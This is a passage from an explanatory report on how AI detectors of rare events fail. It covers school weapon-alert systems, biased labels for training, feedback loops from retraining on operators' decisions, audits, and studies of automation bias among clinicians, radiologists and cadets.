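If fewer people receive alerts, fewer people can also correct a wrong cancellation. If the reviewers dismissed an alert about a real gun, a principal who recognised the danger might be the only person able to call for help in time. A school could keep this safeguard by letting principals see alerts but requiring them to speak to a reviewer before calling the police, unless they can see a gun themselves. At Kenwood, the principal reportedly tried to contact safety staff, so this rule would work only if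 someone always answered.

Stoddard said that Charles County had not had any false positives. He probably meant that no false alarm had led to a police response, because this report counts an alert on a student with a toy weapon as a false alarm. The comparison between the two counties is also weak evidence that sending alerts to fewer people prevents mistakes. Baltimore County's spokeswoman pointed out that its district serves many more students. Baltimore County had one widely reported armed stop in about two years, so a district with a quarter as many alerts would most likely have had none, even if it had sent them to as many people.

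The AI Incident Database also lists a reported false Omnilert alert at Parkville High that led to students being relocated.

### A Wi-Fi weapon sensor in Hempfield

Cameras cannot detect a gun inside a backpack, so some schools have tried sensors that could. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) describes a trial of CurvePoint's Wi-AI system at Hempfield Area High School. Small sensors near the entrances measure how people and the things they carry change the Wi-Fi signals around them. Software then checks for patterns associated with a weapon and can alert staff by text, email or dashboard.

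The school was one of several in Pennsylvania that agreed to help train the system. During the trial, the system often mistook binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons. The district had hoped for 95% accuracy, which could have made Wi-AI the school's main security system, but the superintendent said it was "not near 95%". The school switched the system off in 2026.

Even 95% accuracy would have been far too low for a main security system. If 2,000 students without guns passed the sensors each morning, a system that was right 95% of the time would raise 100 false alarms a day.

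The cause of Wi-AI's errors is uncertain too. CurvePoint's chief executive blamed "environmental challenges that affect reliability and consistency". The system may have had too few examples of real guns, or bottles and guns may change Wi-Fi signals so similarly that more examples would not help.

The trial did less harm than the false alarm at Kenwood. CurvePoint said the school was a testing site rather than an operational deployment, and the district will get its money back. The district remains open to testing the technology again. It is keeping the OpenGate walk-through detectors that its secondary schools have used for two years. WPXI's *Hempfield Area School District is adding weapons detection systems* (2026) reports that the district is also buying them for its five elementary schools for $121,000, which a federal grant will cover.

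## How missed rare events return to the training data

People supply many of the labels that detectors learn from, so errors can also pass from people to detectors. Companies often have several people label each case to reduce labelling errors, but this can fail when events are rare.

### When a majority vote increases misses

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, first reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous cells, called blasts, and harmless ones. One group worked mostly on sets of images in which 10% were blasts, and knew this percentage in advance. These students missed 51.1% of the blasts on average.

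Epping and colleagues then randomly picked seven students' answers for each image and took the majority answer. In most conditions, the majority made fewer errors than individuals did. But when only 10% of images were blasts, the majority missed more blasts than a single student did, and the miss rate rose as the number of votes increased from one to seven.

If three independent annotators each have a probability p of being right about a blast, the majority is right with probability:

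p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. Students who miss 51.1% of blasts have p = 0.489, so the majority of three is right 48.4% of the time, and the majority of seven about 47.6%. Voting favours whichever answer each person is more likely to give, so it improves accuracy only when p is above 0.5.

The formula assumes that all blasts are equally hard to recognise. If some are harder, voting can increase the misses on those even when the average annotator is usually right. Suppose half the blasts are easy and half are hard, and annotators miss 10% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. A majority of three misses about 3% of the easy blasts but 65% of the hard ones. The overall miss rate only falls from 35% to 34%, and nearly all the remaining errors are on hard blasts. A detector trained on these labels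 would learn that most hard blasts are harmless.

### Changing the feedback that annotators receive

Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images had known answers, which users saw after responding, and their performance on these images decided who won. Users got no feedback on the other images, which the researchers used to measure labelling errors.

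Blasts always made up 20% of the images without feedback. Among the images with feedback, they made up 20% for some users and 50% for others. Some users answered yes or no, while others gave the probability that the cell was a blast. The researchers combined nine answers to label each image.

The table gives approximate error rates when blasts made up 20% of the feedback images. The last two rows show the effect of recalibration, which adjusts the stated probabilities to match the known answers more closely.

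| Type of label | Individual misses | Individual false alarms | Combined misses | Combined false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 35–40% | 10–15% | 28% | under 3% |
| Probability | 35–40% | 10–15% | between 9% and 28% | under 3% |
| Probability, recalibrated for each person | 58% | 3% | 55% | under 3% |
| Probability, recalibrated for each person and then for the group | as above | as above | 9% | 3% |

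Raising the share of blasts among the feedback images to 50% reduced misses and increased false alarms for every type of label. The two error rates became much closer, although the share of blasts among the other images had not changed.

Feedback also mattered when 803 users of a medical labelling app judged whether skin lesions were melanomas. Wolfe's *How one block of trials influences the next* reports that users who received feedback missed more melanomas when melanomas were rare. Users who received no feedback missed fewer when melanomas were rare, but this difference was not statistically significant. The students in the blood-cell experiment received no feedback during the main task, but knowing that blasts were rare may have influenced them in a similar way.

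Balanced feedback could cause trouble when events are much rarer than 20%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, each extra percentage point in the false alarm rate would add about 100 false event labels for every real event. A company could have an expert check every case that annotators label as an event, but the cost would grow with the number of false alarms.

### Recalibrating the labels

The recalibration uses this formula, where s is the stated probability and r is the recalibrated one:

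ln(r / (1 − r)) = α × ln(s / (1 − s)) + β

The researchers chose α and β to fit the images with known answers. A positive β raises every probability. With α = 1 and β = 1.5, for example, a stated probability of 30% becomes 66%, so the label changes from harmless to blast.

Recalibrating each person's answers separately made misses more common when only 20% of the feedback images were blasts. Epping and colleagues explain that this method can be unstable when each person has seen few images with known answers. Someone who labelled the minimum of 200 images would have seen about 67 with known answers, 13 of them blasts.

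Recalibrating the group's combined answers worked much better because those answers were consistently too low. In one example, about three-quarters of the images with a combined probability between 29% and 43% were blasts, so raising these probabilities corrected many misses and caused few false alarms. The unlabelled set contained 150 blasts and 600 harmless images. At the rates in the table, yes-or-no labels would miss 42 of the blasts, while the fully recalibrated labels would miss about 14 and wrongly mark about 18 harmless images as blasts.

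The method needs events with known labels. Epping and colleagues had 116 blasts, which is more examples than many operators have recorded of a rare machine fault or a new kind of attack.

### Networks trained on the labels

Epping and colleagues then trained image-recognition networks on each set of labels and tested them against the specialists' diagnoses. When blasts made up 20% of the feedback images, yes-or-no labels missed 28% of blasts and the networks trained on them missed slightly fewer, 24%, perhaps because training averaged out some random errors. Networks trained on the fully recalibrated labels missed the fewest blasts in this condition.

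The study did not include a network trained on the specialists' own labels, so it is unclear how many of the misses perfect labels would have prevented. In every condition, the networks' probabilities were also less well calibrated than the labels they were trained on, so the finished detector's probabilities still need to be checked even if the labels are corrected.

### Retraining on operators' decisions

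Once a detector is in use, its operators' decisions can become labels for the next version. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers commonly train alert filters on analysts' past decisions. *REFINE* (2026), a system for triaging security alerts, takes its labels from analysts' decisions to forward or dismiss alerts. It treats disagreements as differences in judgement rather than errors, since organisations have different priorities and tolerate different risks. But if an analyst dismisses an alert about a real attack, the label is wrong whatever the organisation's priorities.

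Suppose 100 real events occur, the detector flags 80 of them, and operators confirm 70% of those alerts. The records then contain 56 labelled events. The other 44 (24 dismissed alerts and 20 events nobody noticed) go into the training data as harmless.

These records also overstate the detector's hit rate. Every labelled event began with an alert, so the rate appears to be 100% instead of 80%. Ndichu and colleagues note that security filters typically aim to suppress fewer than 2% of real attacks. If the labels come from analysts, a filter could appear to meet this target while suppressing many attacks that analysts had also dismissed.

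The harm depends on which events are missing. If the 44 missing events were a random selection, an ideal classifier would learn probabilities 56% of their true size but still rank cases correctly, so engineers could compensate by lowering the threshold. But the missing events are more likely to be the ones that are hard to recognise.

For example, 60 of the 100 events might be of a common type and 40 of an unusual type, with operators confirming 50 of the common events and only 6 of the unusual ones. For a case with a true probability of 40%, the new detector would learn a probability of about 33% if the case resembled the common type, but only 6% if it resembled the unusual type. It would rank the unusual case lower although both were equally dangerous. It would also raise fewer alerts on such cases, giving operators fewer chances to label them correctly in the next round.

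### Tests of the loop on real records

The loop is hard to measure in a working system because nobody knows how many events are missing from the records. In *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by using records from three African countries that had inspected nearly all imports, so the records showed which fraudulent goods a detector would have let through.

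The researchers simulated several years in which a detector chose 10% of goods for inspection and was retrained every week on the results. One version inspected only the goods with the highest fraud scores. Another chose a tenth of its inspections, or 1% of all goods, at random. The table shows the extra duty each version collected near the end of the simulation, as a share of the most that any choice of inspections could have collected.

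| Country | Fraudulent imports | Highest scores only | With random inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1.6% | 60% | 62% |
| N | 4.1% | 83% | 84% |
| T | 8.2% | 16% | 57% |

In country T, trade patterns changed sharply, and one type of goods, for instance, began to come mainly from a different country. The detector that inspected only familiar risks kept receiving new labels but learned little from them. In the other two countries, random inspections made almost no difference, so the feedback loop does not always cause serious harm.

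The simulated detector learned only from inspected goods. A system that also learned from uninspected goods, treating them as harmless, might deteriorate further. However, fraud was much more common in these records than attacks or equipment faults usually are, and the simulation assumed that inspectors were always right.

Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, found a similar problem in simulations of insurance claims. A model that always sent the most suspicious claims for investigation could fail to learn which features indicated fraud, however many claims it saw. Choosing claims at random, but making suspicious ones more likely to be chosen, appeared to solve this.

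False alarms can enter the training data too. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, using records of about 31,000 patients. They assumed that if the model wrongly predicted a death, doctors might stop treatment and the patient would die, making the prediction appear correct. When doctors always trusted the model, retraining on these outcomes made it worse than a model that nobody had updated since 1997. False alarms increased with each update, but ROC-AUC could remain stable, so engineers monitoring only that measure would have missed the increase. The effect was much smaller when doctors were sceptical of the model.

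In a later simulation, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) found that a threshold with fewer false alarms slowed the decline (*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*). They also calculated that if 99% of cases are harmless, a false-alarm rate of 1% could mislabel 0.99% of all cases as events, almost doubling the number labelled as events.

Fraud systems can add false fraud labels to the training data without any human judgement. According to *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), companies never learn whether the cases their detectors classify as fraud were fraudulent. If they label all of them as fraud, the next model learns to repeat the false alarms.

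A timely repair prevents the failure that would have confirmed an alert, so a maintenance system that labels cases by later failures will record the warning signs as harmless. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) describes how updating a risk score that already prompts people to intervene can make its probabilities inaccurate. Plants can avoid mislabeling these cases by recording what the crew found inside the machine. There seem to be no published measurements of how much this feedback has harmed working maintenance or security systems.

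### Audits of unflagged cases

Random audits can find events that neither the detector nor the operator noticed. *Challenging Gradient Boosted Decision Trees with Tabular Transformers for Fraud Detection* (Krutikov, Kiriukhin and colleagues, 2024) reports that in some kinds of fraud detection, analysts cannot label every case and concentrate on high-risk ones, so companies often have them label a small random sample of all cases as well. The random sample avoids the bias of labelling mainly high-risk cases but adds significant labelling costs. Companies often train their detectors on this sample alone, which leaves most of their data unused. Krutikov and colleagues got better results by first training a network on tens of millions of other cases and then adjusting it with the random sample.

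Audits take a lot of work when events are rare. In the earlier illustration, suppose the 100 events occur among a million cases, and the detector also raises 1,000 false alarms, all of which operators dismiss. The 20 unflagged events are then among almost 999,000 harmless cases, so an auditor would have to check about 50,000 cases to find one. At five minutes each, this would take one person about two years.

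Checking dismissed alerts would be far quicker, because 24 of the 1,024 are real, or about one in 43. Engineers could then check cases that scored just below the threshold. If half the unflagged events were among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged cases, checking 1,000 of these would find one on average, compared with 0.02 in a random sample of the same size. Engineers would still need to check some low-scoring cases, because a completely unfamiliar event might score low. They would also have to give more weight to events from the groups they sampled less often, or their estimate of the miss rate would be wrong.

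Finding nothing in an audit is weak evidence unless the audit is large. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, gives a formula for the smallest number of checks n that could show, with no events found, that the share of events among unflagged cases is below a limit a:

n = ln(δ) / ln(1 − a)

δ is the accepted chance of being wrong, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence. At that confidence, a limit of 1% requires about 300 checks, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000.

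Audits also take time that the same people need for alerts. Deng simulated a fraud system that approved payments automatically only when audits had shown this to be safe enough, and sent the rest to analysts. On one set of online payments, analysts had to review 27.0% of all payments when the audit rate was 5%, 23.2% at 10% and 37.6% at 30%. With too few audits, the system lacked the evidence to approve many payments by itself. At 30%, the extra audits added more work than they removed.

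Auditors can also miss real events, especially when they expect only one in 50,000 cases, because people are more likely to overlook rare targets (the low-prevalence effect). Adding known events to the cases auditors review, as airports do with artificial threats, could help and would also measure how often auditors miss events.

### Waiting for confirmation

Some missed events become known later, so engineers can improve the labels by waiting. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that a real system blocked only 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and most of the rest within a week to ten days. A detector that retrained every night and treated all unreported payments as genuine would learn the wrong label for most of the previous day's frauds. Waiting ten days would correct many of these labels, but the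 detector would be slower to learn about new kinds of fraud.

Delayed labels also weaken audits. Deng simulated auditing 10% of payments in another set of card payments. The audits gave enough evidence to approve some payments automatically in 25.4% of cases when labels arrived immediately, but in 2.9% when labels arrived seven hours late. Deng also proves that engineers cannot use old labels to guarantee a detector's current error rate unless they assume a limit on how fast that rate can change.

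Even a long wait does not reveal every event. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes that some customers rarely check their card statements, so they may never report a fraud. Network intrusions can stay hidden for longer than card fraud. In the Target breach, the attackers had been in the network for a month when the company learned of them. A detector retrained weekly on data that treated unreported activity as normal could have learned from the attackers' behaviour about four times by then. Engineers can reduce this risk by marking unreported activity as unconfirmed instead of normal, but the detector would then have fewer confirmed examples of normal behaviour to learn from.

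## How often a detector's errors become operator errors

An operator can stop a detector's error from doing harm, for example by spotting a fault the detector missed or by dismissing a false alarm. If the operator repeats the error or acts on it, the error propagates. Researchers use several measures of how often errors propagate. These measures are easy to confuse because each is a percentage of a different total.

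### Three measures of propagation

The overturn rate measures the effect of wrong advice. People judge each case alone, then judge it again with the detector's output:

overturn rate = correct judgements that become wrong / correct judgements followed by wrong advice

If a radiologist correctly clears 50 scans, software then wrongly marks a tumour on each, and the radiologist changes five answers, the overturn rate is 10%.

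The effect of silence applies to real events that raise no alert. It compares operators' misses with those of people who judge the same events without a detector:

effect of silence = h(silent) − unaided miss rate on the same events

Here h(silent) has the same meaning as in the earlier formula for the joint miss rate.

The third measure is the probability of harm given a failure, or the share of all the detector's errors that end in harm. It depends on more than the operator, because a colleague may catch the operator's wrong decision, or the decision may not matter.

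### Cases that are hard for both

A study that doesn't include unaided operators for comparison can mistake errors on difficult cases for over-reliance. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, examined 114,229 mammograms from past screening, of which 864 (0.76%) came from women diagnosed with breast cancer within a year. They ran the AI model Mirai on the images long after radiologists had read them, so its scores could not have influenced their readings.

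At one threshold, Mirai rated 223 of the cancers as low risk. Radiologists had missed 82 of these (37%), but only 66 (10%) of the 641 cancers that Mirai rated higher. They had not seen Mirai's scores, so over-reliance cannot explain the gap. The cancers that were hard for the model were also hard for people. If the radiologists had seen the scores, the same gap would have looked like strong evidence of over-reliance, and comparing the 37% with their average miss rate of 17% would have been just as misleading.

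If a clinic had let Mirai clear the low-risk mammograms without a radiologist, Mirai would have missed 223 cancers. Radiologists would have caught only 141 of them, so attributing all 223 misses to the AI would overstate the additional misses by more than half.

Some striking results lack a comparison with readers working without AI. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* reports that when the AI missed an abnormality, readers followed it in 70% of cases. That figure includes any readers who would have missed the abnormality anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. Very experienced readers were right on 82% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and on 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were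 80% and 20%. Correct suggestions probably helped readers, so these drops overstate how much wrong suggestions lowered accuracy compared with no suggestions.

### The pathology experiment

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. More than half the experts had over 15 years of experience. All 28 judged 20 images without AI and, at least two weeks later, the same images with an AI model's estimates. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

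Laboratories need at least 25% tumour cells for one common kind of DNA test, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, the expert switched to the AI's side. These switches corrected 29 wrong judgements but overturned 38 correct ones (about 7% of aided estimates).

The overturn rate defined above must be higher than 7%, because the 560 estimates include cases in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start, and this error could not occur in those cases. If the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong in 150 of them, for example, the overturn rate would be 25%.

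On the other hand, the AI may not have caused all 38 changes. Someone who estimates 27% one day might estimate 23% two weeks later without any advice. No group repeated the task without AI, so the experiment cannot separate this ordinary inconsistency from the AI's influence.

The AI reduced the experts' average error from about 14 to 12 percentage points, even though it made more correct judgements wrong than wrong judgements correct. Both can happen because an estimate can cross the threshold while getting closer to the true figure. If the true figure is 26%, changing an estimate from 40% to 24% makes it more accurate but moves it to the wrong side of a 25% threshold.

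Overturned judgements were equally common with and without a countdown, at 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. Their average error was 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. There is better evidence that experts moved further towards the AI's estimates when they were short of time. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54. A countdown on each image may affect people differently from a long queue of samples, the usual source of time pressure in a laboratory.

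The experts partly recognised bad advice. When the AI's estimate was closer to the truth than their own, they gave it a weight of 0.74 in their final answer, compared with 0.30 when it was further away. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

This experiment is also one of the few in which the AI's errors can be linked to its training data. Rosbach and colleagues trained a working model on one collection of breast cancer images, but most of the test images came from two other collections, one of them of bowel cancer. The model was very accurate on about half of the test images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers attribute these errors to differences between the collections. However, the problem was unfamiliar images rather than rare events, and they did not test a model trained on more varied data.

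### Experts given wrong or withheld advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of wrong advice and withheld advice in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They gave 259 hospital clinicians descriptions of real patients who were struggling to breathe. The clinicians decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease or any combination. They judged three patients without AI, then six with it.

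The researchers focused on diagnoses that the AI mostly got wrong. Without AI, clinicians failed to give a needed treatment in 31% of cases. When they saw the AI's predictions, this rose to 41%, and unnecessary treatment rose from 40% to 55%. Another group saw a message that the AI deferred to the clinician instead of these predictions. Unnecessary treatment fell to 41%, nearly the rate without AI, but missed treatment remained high at 42%.

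The lack of an AI prediction therefore seems to have added about 11 percentage points to the miss rate, even though clinicians had confirmed they understood that it was neutral. They may have paid more attention to the diagnoses for which the AI did give a prediction. Fatigue could also have contributed, because the cases without AI always came first. Most of the misses, 31 of the 42 percentage points, would probably have happened without any AI.

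*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI's false alarms had no effect on the most experienced radiologists. Nine radiologists examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, once with AI and once without. On ten of the scans, the AI marked at least one harmless spot. Very experienced radiologists rated 63% of these spots as certainly harmless whether or not they saw the marks. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 63% without the marks to 23% with them.

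Each group had only three radiologists, so the study could have missed a moderate effect on the experienced ones. It also did not test their response to an aneurysm that the AI had missed. Many of the radiologists said they trusted the software to find nearly everything, so the absence of a mark might have influenced them more than false marks did. Two said they would feel compelled to order further tests after an AI alert even if they doubted it, because of the legal risk. A false alarm can then lead to an unnecessary procedure without changing the radiologist's judgment.

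Experts may also question AI more than they question each other. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms after a first reader, randomly either AI or another radiologist. After accounting for whether the first opinion was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that opinion came from AI, mostly because second readers corrected more of the AI's false alarms. Final accuracy was still lower with AI (81% against 85%) because it raised more false alarms than the radiologists did.

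Second readers failed to correct 32 of the 52 cancers that AI or human first readers missed, and 201 of their 394 false alarms. The second readers always had a first opinion, so it is unknown how many of those 32 cancers they would have missed without one. They corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses, perhaps because the masses looked more like cancer.

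Military trainees resisted wrong advice better than civilians. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested how well 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for members of the public of similar age and education. Judging by the number of trials, these percentages seem to include trials in which the advice was correct. In an analysis of wrong advice alone, the estimates were 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

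The table compares the results. None of the experiments used a base rate close to those of real rare events.

| Study | Participants | Base rate in the experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | None, as the task was to estimate a percentage | 7% of all aided estimates changed from right to wrong |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 259 clinicians | Not stated | Misses rose from 31% to 41% with mostly wrong advice and 42% with withheld advice |
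| Kim and colleagues | 3 very experienced radiologists | At least 50% of scans (about 2% of people have an aneurysm) | No change in the share of false marks rated certainly harmless |
| Sossavi and colleagues | 4 radiologists as second readers | 39% of women (0.6% in screening) | 62% of first readers' misses and 51% of their false alarms remained |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets | Not stated | Cadets followed about 8% of wrong advice |

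These percentages have different denominators, so they can't be meaningfully averaged. The experiments suggest that wrong advice has a smaller effect on people who know the task well. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the same pattern. Nine of the studies it reviewed reported over-reliance on AI and four did not. All four used experts doing tasks that suited their work, while five of the nine recruited online workers who had no stake in the outcome.

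The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when corrections took extra work. An operator who has to open a machine or a suitcase to check an alert does far more work than a participant clicking on a screen.

Experiments may also underestimate over-reliance because their detectors fail so often. In the Dratsch experiment, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, half of the aided cases included predictions chosen because they were likely to mislead. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more over-reliance errors with aids that are consistently accurate. A detector of very rare events can seem consistently accurate for years if it rarely raises an alert.

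### From failure to harm

A company also needs to know how much harm its detector's errors are likely to cause. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose a Bayesian framework that divides the expected loss per decision into three parts:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm | failure, A) × average loss when harm occurs

A is the level of automation, from 0 to 1. It is the highest of three scores, which measure how much authority the system has, how hard it is to override, and how slowly people detect its failures.

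In one of their examples, a lender's AI system handles 1,000 applications a month and fails on 3% of them. Each failure that causes harm costs $50,000. The lender loses about $1,275,000 a month if 85% of failures cause harm, and $225,000 if human reviewers reduce that share to 15%. The 85% and 15% are invented, and the 15% may be optimistic, since reviewers in the experiment by Sossavi and colleagues left about half of the first readers' errors in place.

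The formula assumes that harm occurs only when the system fails. This excludes cases like the Target breach, where the detector was right but staff did not act on its alert. The formula also assumes that the level of automation does not affect how often the system fails. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that this second assumption may be false, for example if companies test highly automated systems more thoroughly.

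Another proposal is to estimate the probability of harm from the system's design, as the chance that a wrong output takes effect before anyone stops it. This also requires assuming that every wrong output that takes effect causes harm, but a false alarm may only lead a crew to spend an hour inspecting a healthy pump.

Another problem with anomaly detectors is that the first two parts of the formula influence each other. A lower threshold catches more events but can make operators dismiss more correct alerts. Misses and false alarms also lead to operator errors in different ways and cause different losses, so a company would need to calculate the loss from each separately.

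Srivastava and Sah leave measuring the three parts to future work. Their main illustration is Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. They assume a probability of harm of 0.9 and a maximum loss of $500 million, then calculate that the probability of failure was about 98%. One disaster is not enough to estimate that probability, because the calculation would give the same answer even if the firm had released software safely a thousand times before.

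Other work can estimate parts of the formula. Tests of a detector estimate how often it fails, although its miss rate is uncertain when the test contains few events. Experiments like those above estimate how often people make the wrong decision when a detector fails. Neither measures how often a wrong decision causes harm at work.

### Why incident databases cannot supply the rates

Incident databases record workplace harm but seldom include failures that did no harm. If a database lists ten harmful failures of a detector, the detector could have failed 20 times or 20,000 times in total, so the probability that a failure causes harm could be 50% or 0.05%.

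Most of the missing cases are ones in which people handled the detector's error correctly. The alert at Kenwood High School became a recorded incident because police drew their guns on a student, while thousands of other alerts in the district ended without a call to the police. Misses are even harder to count, because a fault that the detector missed may leave nothing to report if a controller notices it, and can't be reported if nobody does.

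Comparisons between systems can also be misleading. For example, a database might list 60 incidents with highly automated systems and 20 with less automated ones, when both kinds are equally common. The two kinds may still be equally dangerous if failures of the highly automated ones are three times as likely to make the news. Srivastava and Sah note that databases over-represent highly visible events and that most do not record the level of automation. They estimate that a reliable comparison would need data on more than 500 incidents and on the number of systems in use.

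Reports of near misses would help estimate how often a detector's errors become operator errors. Pilots and air traffic controllers can report near misses confidentially, but healthcare has no equally standard system for those involving AI. Even with such a system, someone has to notice the error and choose to report it, so automatic logs would give a better count.

### What a study of the whole chain would need

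To trace errors from skewed training data to operators' decisions, researchers would need four kinds of record:

- how many examples of each type of event the training data contained
- the detector's score for every case, including those that raised no alert
- the operator's decision on each case, preferably with a first judgement made before seeing the output
- the truth about each case, established later from other evidence

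The last of these is often missing. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) compares an AI assistant's verdicts with analysts' decisions at a working security operations centre. The AI and the analysts disagreed outright on seven cases, and each time the AI suspected an attack and the analyst did not. The AI was clearly wrong in one case, but either verdict was defensible in the other six. An attack that both had missed would not have shown up as a disagreement.

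Records alone would not show what caused the errors, so researchers would also have to hide the detector's output on a random share of cases and measure what operators miss without it. To test the effect of class imbalance, they would need at least two detectors that differed only in how many events their training data contained.

Such a study would be very large. Suppose operators working alone miss 37% of the events that the detector fails to flag, as the radiologists did with the cancers Mirai rated low, and operators who rely on the lack of an alert miss 47%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need about 380 such events with the detector and 380 without. At the rates Bernstein and colleagues found, that would take about 390,000 mammograms. For events that occur once in 10,000 cases, with a detector that misses 10% of them, it would take 76 million cases.

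Researchers could reduce these numbers by inserting known events, as airports do with artificial threats. But if they inserted many, operators would come to expect them and would probably miss a smaller share than in normal work.
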